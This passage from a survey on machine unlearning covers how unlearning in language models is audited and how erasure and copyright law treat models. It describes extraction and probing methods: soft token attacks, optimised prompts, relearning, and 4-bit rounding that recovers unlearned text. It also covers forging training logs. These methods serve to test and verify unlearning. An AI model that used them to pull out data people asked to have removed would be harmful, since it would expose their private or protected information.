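*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that these attacks can make a model output answers it was never trained on. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft token attack adds extra lists that match no real word and adjusts them until the model outputs a chosen answer, so the attacker must already know the answer. On TOFU, the attack needed an average of 3.07 soft tokens with a Llama-2 model that had never been trained on TOFU's fictional authors, 2.95 with one that had, and 3.06 to 3.40 after various unlearning methods. None of the differences was statistically significant. A single soft token could make a model output 150 random characters, and ten could produce more than 400. Random strings were almost certainly never in the training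 data, so a successful attack is not evidence that the model has retained the information it outputs.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, extend the criticism to relearning tests. They took Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other authors it had never encountered, so the dataset must contain patterns that help a model guess. A relearning test that uses these questions could therefore appear to show a model recovering knowledge it never had.

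This objection is strong against relearning tests on TOFU but weaker against Deeb and Roger's, which used facts chosen so that none could be inferred from another. Xiao and colleagues' later results also help to answer it. With their best defence, accuracy after the same kind of relearning stayed fairly close to chance, which would be unlikely if the relearning itself taught the model many of the answers.

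Feng and colleagues' argument is less convincing for optimised prompts made of ordinary tokens. They calculate that a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Giving the right letter for 55% of WMDP's roughly 1,300 biology questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the string could hold those answers. But the researchers who built the attack tuned its strings on fewer than ten questions, so the strings seem unlikely to contain answers to the rest.

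The experiment by Feng and colleagues is better evidence. They trained a copy of a small model on the test and used that copy to tune a string. Adding the string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, though it may partly have helped the model use knowledge it already had. In a separate test on an unlearned model, an optimised string gave 53.9% accuracy when the model only had to choose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit and report how much information an attack could add, and test several answer formats. Comparing results with a control model that never saw the forget set would reveal most of the remaining errors.

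### Checking from outside

So far, testers have had the forget set, the model's weights and often a reference model. Someone who has asked a company to delete their data can usually only question the chatbot, and a refusal to answer may come from a filter rather than from unlearning. Membership inference needs the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, which many commercial services withhold.

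Even with those probabilities, the method is weak on large models. It worked in MUSE because the original model had nearly memorized the texts, whereas ordinary training uses most documents only once or a few times. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. One reason is that a new article often shares many phrases with articles in the training data. If an attack fails to detect someone's record after unlearning, that is poor evidence of deletion, because it would probably have failed beforehand too.

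A checker with the weights can examine the model's internal activity. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) run the original model, which still knows the fact, on a sentence that contains it. At one layer they replace the model's activity with the reference model's activity on the same sentence. If the original model had encoded the fact there, the log-probability of the correct words drops. They then repeat the step with the unlearned model's activity. A similar drop means that the fact is missing at that layer, and almost no drop means that it is still there. Writing R for the drop with the reference model and U for the drop with the unlearned one, and counting a negative U as zero, the score for a fact is

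depth = Σ min(U, R) / Σ R,

added up over the layers where R exceeds 0.05. Suppose R is 2.0 at one layer and 1.0 at another, and U is 0.5 and 1.0. The score is then 1.5/3.0 = 0.5, so unlearning has erased about half of what the original model encoded.

In tests on models with one billion parameters, the score roughly matched the share of the forget set that a model had never seen. It was 0.15 for 10%, 0.50 for 50% and 1.00 for 100%. Lee, Kim and Jo also compared 20 measures by how well they distinguished models trained on the forget set from models that were not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their own score reached 0.971, TOFU's truth ratio 0.947 and the standard membership inference tests 0.816 to 0.907. The truth ratio was much less stable when the researchers put the models through brief relearning.

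Checking a deletion request with activation patching requires the original model and a reference model as well as the unlearned one. A developer who had already trained a suitable reference model could release that model instead. The technique is therefore more useful for choosing between unlearning methods on small models than for checking a particular deletion from a large one.

### Auditing the procedure

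Even complete access to the weights may not settle whether a developer used a record in training. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) explain why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. A training batch that contains the record can change the parameters in almost the same way as one that does not. A developer could therefore take the log of a real training run, replace every batch containing the record, and present a plausible history in which the record was never used. Both histories are consistent with the same weights, to within a small error. Citing this work, Maini and colleagues say that in some cases even the whole course of training is not enough for an audit. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced a model, so a developer can prove it only by letting someone audit that procedure.

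Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023) reply in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the "small error" matters. They give conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same parameters. These conditions held at every saved copy of a model they checked, including copies that the earlier approach would have counted as forgeable. Small errors also grew as training continued. A log that an auditor can reproduce bit for bit is therefore much harder to fake than one that only has to match approximately. The conclusion about procedure still holds, because the auditor needs the log as well as the weights.

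Abdullah X's replay system shows what such a log could look like. An auditor could rerun the training without the deleted records and check that the result matched the released model exactly. This would require the training data, compatible hardware and software, and about as much computation as the deletion itself. When there are many deletion requests, that can approach the computation needed for the whole training run.

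Cryptographic proofs can let an auditor verify unlearning without seeing the data. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme in which the developer publishes a short proof that it trained the model on a particular hidden dataset. After a deletion, the developer supplies another proof that it ran the agreed unlearning procedure and that the record is absent from the new dataset. Anyone can check these proofs quickly, but producing them takes far more computation than the training itself. The experiments covered linear regression, logistic regression, and neural networks far smaller than today's language models.

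A proof of this kind shows only that the developer ran the agreed procedure. That establishes removal of the record if the procedure is exact unlearning, but not if it is fine-tuning with NPO. The proof does not cover other copies of the same text in the dataset, and it cannot show that the developer has destroyed the old model.

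## Whether unlearning can satisfy privacy and copyright law

Courts and regulators rarely ask for mathematical proof, but they must decide whether the law requires removal or only suppression. The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR applies only in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, the person withdraws consent or successfully objects, or the processing was unlawful. It also has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some research. A valid request clearly covers the training dataset. It covers the trained model only if the model itself contains personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about whether models do.

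### Does a language model contain personal data?

HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, argues that a language model contains no personal data because it stores only numerical relationships between tokens. The model doesn't contain the name "Mia Müller", only fragments such as "Mü" and "ller" and a learned tendency for one to follow the other. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has treated vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person's property, but the paper argues that a token has no such function. It also discounts extraction attacks, which take expertise and money and may be illegal, because the CJEU considers only lawful means of identification that don't require disproportionate effort. On this view, people can demand erasure from a chatbot's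 inputs and outputs but not from the model, and a company may use a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

The argument from fragments is weak because a text file also consists of a few dozen reusable characters and stores a text by fixing their order. A model that completes a passage word for word has fixed the order too. Hamburg adds that no key can restore the whole training set, but an erasure request concerns one person's data, so it doesn't matter whether the rest is recoverable. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) treats the prompt as the key. On this view, whether a model holds someone's data depends on how likely anyone is to enter a prompt that produces it, which can differ between applications.

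The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, also concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires that the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model be insignificant, and that the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, be insignificant too. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

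In principle, unlearning could help a developer pass this test. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model, even if its training was unlawful. But the developer has to demonstrate anonymity, and evidence that unlearned data can be recovered makes that difficult. For example, 4-bit rounding is a routine way to run open models, so a regulator could hardly dismiss it as an unlikely means of recovering data. The test also covers everyone whose data went into the model, so unlearning one person's record would not make the model anonymous.

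### What European regulators accept

The EDPB mentions unlearning as an extra safeguard. Many developers train on personal data without consent by relying on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. Safeguards can tip that balance in the developer's favour. The EDPB's examples include output filters, training techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data, and a channel for reporting memorised data so that the developer can consider unlearning it. It warns against confusing these safeguards with measures the GDPR already requires. A developer can therefore cite unlearning to help justify its processing without having shown that unlearning satisfies an erasure request.

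If the training was unlawful, regulators can order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, and the EDPB says regulators may consider whether retraining would remedy the violation.

The French authority, CNIL, gives more practical advice on individual requests in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). It starts from the position that large language models generally do contain personal data. The two main responses it identifies are retraining, which is the most effective, and filters, for cases where retraining is impossible or disproportionate. CNIL calls unlearning a promising field of research and allows other effective methods, but it does not list approximate unlearning as a standard response.

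A developer can collect requests and handle them all at once by retraining periodically. The GDPR normally allows one month to respond, with two more for complex or numerous requests, and a filter can suppress the data until the next version is ready. Retraining the largest models every three months would be very expensive, so the filter may have to stay in place much longer. The CNIL accepts filters only if the developer shows that they are effective and that users can't get round them. It also expects developers to give users the updated model and encourage them to delete old copies. That is feasible for a model that a company runs on its own website, but much harder for one that thousands of people have downloaded.

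The CNIL prefers filters that detect and mask personal data in general over filters that rely on a list of people who have complained. The list itself needs protection, and the model's answers can help outsiders work out who is on it. In late 2024, users similarly noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had earlier falsely described as a convicted criminal.

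Whether a developer may refuse a request depends on the harm to the person and the cost of complying. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a language model that correctly describes public figures' roles. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining would cost so much. In another, an insurance model reveals details of a customer's financial settlement, and its operator must in principle offer a solution. The CNIL warns that if unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

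Under the guidance, a developer that can't find someone's data in its model may ask the person making the request for prompts that bring it out. Ordinary prompts miss much of what a model has memorised, so the person could fail to find one that works even though their data is recoverable. Developers that can't identify people in their training data also don't have to keep the data just to answer requests, and without it they can't retrain.

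### The proposed GDPR amendment

The EU may soon add a similar preference to the GDPR for removing data, with suppression as the fallback. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would allow developers to process sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that remains in an AI system despite efforts to keep it out. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the Commission as saying that developers must remove such data once they identify it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, notably if it required re-engineering the model, they would instead have to keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties.

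The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, their version allows the fallback where deletion is not technically possible. If the final law says this, the change of wording could matter a great deal, because retraining a large model is extremely expensive but seldom impossible for a developer that still has the data.

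None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by an Austrian privacy group, says that the member states' text creates "massive loopholes for AI". EAIF (2026), an AI industry group, had made the opposite objection to the Commission's draft, pointing out that a developer must process sensitive data to detect it. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states would keep the current definition of personal data. The argument over whether a model contains personal data would therefore continue. The fallback is also a condition for using sensitive data rather than a rule about Article 17, although a developer facing an erasure request would surely cite it.

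### Suppression as a form of delisting

There is a precedent for accepting suppression, which Bogen and colleagues compare to the delisting of search results. In 2019 the CJEU held that Google had to remove certain links from its results in EU countries, but not from every version of its search engine worldwide. Google did not have to delete the underlying information, and the delisting only had to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" Europeans from reaching the links by searching for a person's name. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to apply a similar test of reasonable effort to models, and to judge a filter by how hard it is to extract the suppressed information.

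The comparison with delisting supports filters on a chatbot that one company controls, but it has limits. Delisting affects searches for a person's name, whereas a model may reveal the same fact when asked a question that doesn't mention the name. A search engine also links to pages that other people publish, while a model's developer has copied the data and trained on it. Nobody can enforce a filter on a model that users run on their own computers, because they can leave it out.

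The right remedy also depends on the reason for the request. If someone objects that a company trained on their data without permission, suppressing the output may not address the complaint at all, as Bogen and colleagues note. Removing the data would address it, even if the new model could still infer things about that person from other people's data. If the complaint is about what the model reveals, removal alone may not be enough. California's privacy regulators, for instance, treat inferences about someone as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile. A filter can block such an inference, but its operator may need to keep the information that the person wants deleted.

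Even a developer willing to retrain would have to decide what to delete. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's photographs covers family pictures, or pictures in which the person is only in the background. Current deletion laws tend to assume that data belong to an identifiable account, but data collected from the web are not organised by account.

### What developers offer

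The large developers' published policies in 2025 did not promise to unlearn anything in a model already in use. OpenAI let people ask it to keep their personal information out of ChatGPT's answers, which is suppression. Meta gave Europeans a form for objecting before it began training on their public posts in May 2025. Google let website owners block the use of their pages for training its Gemini models. Anthropic let people opt out of training on their conversations with its chatbot, Claude, but warned that this would not affect models already trained or in training. The Meta, Google and Anthropic measures keep data out of future training, so they help most when people use them early.

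### Is a model a copy?

As with personal data, copyright law raises the question of whether a model's parameters contain the protected material. If they contain a copy of a protected work, the developer may be infringing copyright even when nobody sees an output. Two European courts reached different results on this question within a week of each other in November 2025.

In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The regional court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, because simple prompts produced recognisable versions of them and the texts were too long for this to be chance. It ruled that memorising the lyrics in the parameters was a reproduction under German law, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover it. In London, the High Court rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image generator, Stable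 Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that this model was not one because it had never stored or reproduced the photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training, for lack of evidence that it took place in the United Kingdom.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had the lyrics in evidence, while the London judge found that the model stored none of the photographs. Both are first-instance rulings, so neither settles the matter, but they have different consequences for unlearning. Under the London reasoning, a rights holder can object only to outputs, which good suppression could prevent. A filter is not enough under the Munich reasoning, because the copy inside the model is itself unlawful.

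Approximate unlearning might help OpenAI in Munich, because the court inferred from the model's outputs that it contained a copy of the lyrics. If prompts no longer produced the lyrics, OpenAI could argue that the copy was gone. GEMA could respond by testing whether the lyrics were recoverable. If rounding the model's weights to 4 bits brought them back, as it did with text from the Harry Potter novels, a court would have good reason to find that the copy had remained in the model.

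### Similarity, fair use and causation

In the United States, the first difficulty is deciding what to unlearn. Copyright protects a work's expression, not its facts or ideas, and an output can infringe if it is "substantially similar" to that expression. Bogen and colleagues point out that courts' tests for substantial similarity are partly subjective and can't be reduced to a formula, so no program can reliably identify infringing outputs. A technique that suppresses copies of one picture of Mickey Mouse may miss copies of another. A filter that recognises Spiderman probably had to be trained on pictures of him, so removing the character from the model may still leave him in the surrounding system.

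Fair use, which allows some copying without permission, makes it even harder to define what unlearning should target. A parody of Spiderman may be lawful while a similar picture sold as a poster is not. Fair use depends on the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original, and a model usually has no information about either. Suppressing everything that looks like Spiderman or removing the source images therefore prevents lawful uses too. Removing the images may not even stop the infringing outputs, as CommonCanvas's version of Mickey Mouse illustrates.

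Developers might also want to use unlearning as evidence in copyright cases, where a claimant has to prove copying and independent creation is a defence. A developer could retrain the model without the claimant's book and show that it still produces a similar passage. Bogen and colleagues argue that this would not rule out the book as the cause, because the remaining data may contain other copies of it or works derived from it. If the passage disappears without the book, the claimant has a stronger argument that the book was the cause, but it is also flawed because chance differences between training runs could make the passage disappear too. Training several models with and without the book would make the comparison more reliable, but it would cost several times as much and would not find the hidden copies.

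### Destroying the data or the model

Under section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act, a court may also order the destruction of infringing copies, and of the articles used to reproduce them, as part of a final judgment. A claimant could argue that a model is such a copy or an article for making them. The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models on this basis in its 2023 complaint. But the power is discretionary, and Bogen and colleagues report that US courts have so far rejected claims that models are themselves derivative works.

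The largest early settlement, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, did not require Anthropic to destroy any model or apply unlearning to one. A federal judge had ruled in June 2025 that training on the claimants' books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the files it had downloaded from pirate libraries, along with copies made from them. File deletion is much easier to define than unlearning, and it suited a case in which the remaining claim was about how Anthropic had obtained the books.

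The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further in privacy cases by ordering companies to delete models. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had derived without users' express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

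An order like this avoids the hardest part of verification, because nobody has to measure how much of a photo's influence remains in a deleted model. But the regulator still has to trust the company to have found and destroyed every copy, and an order can't recall a model that the public has already downloaded. Deleting the model also destroys what it learned from data the company was entitled to use. That loss may be acceptable for a face recognition model built from one app's photos. But a general language model learns from the work of millions of people, and Bogen and colleagues think that requiring its deletion because one of them asks would probably be an extreme reading of Article 17.
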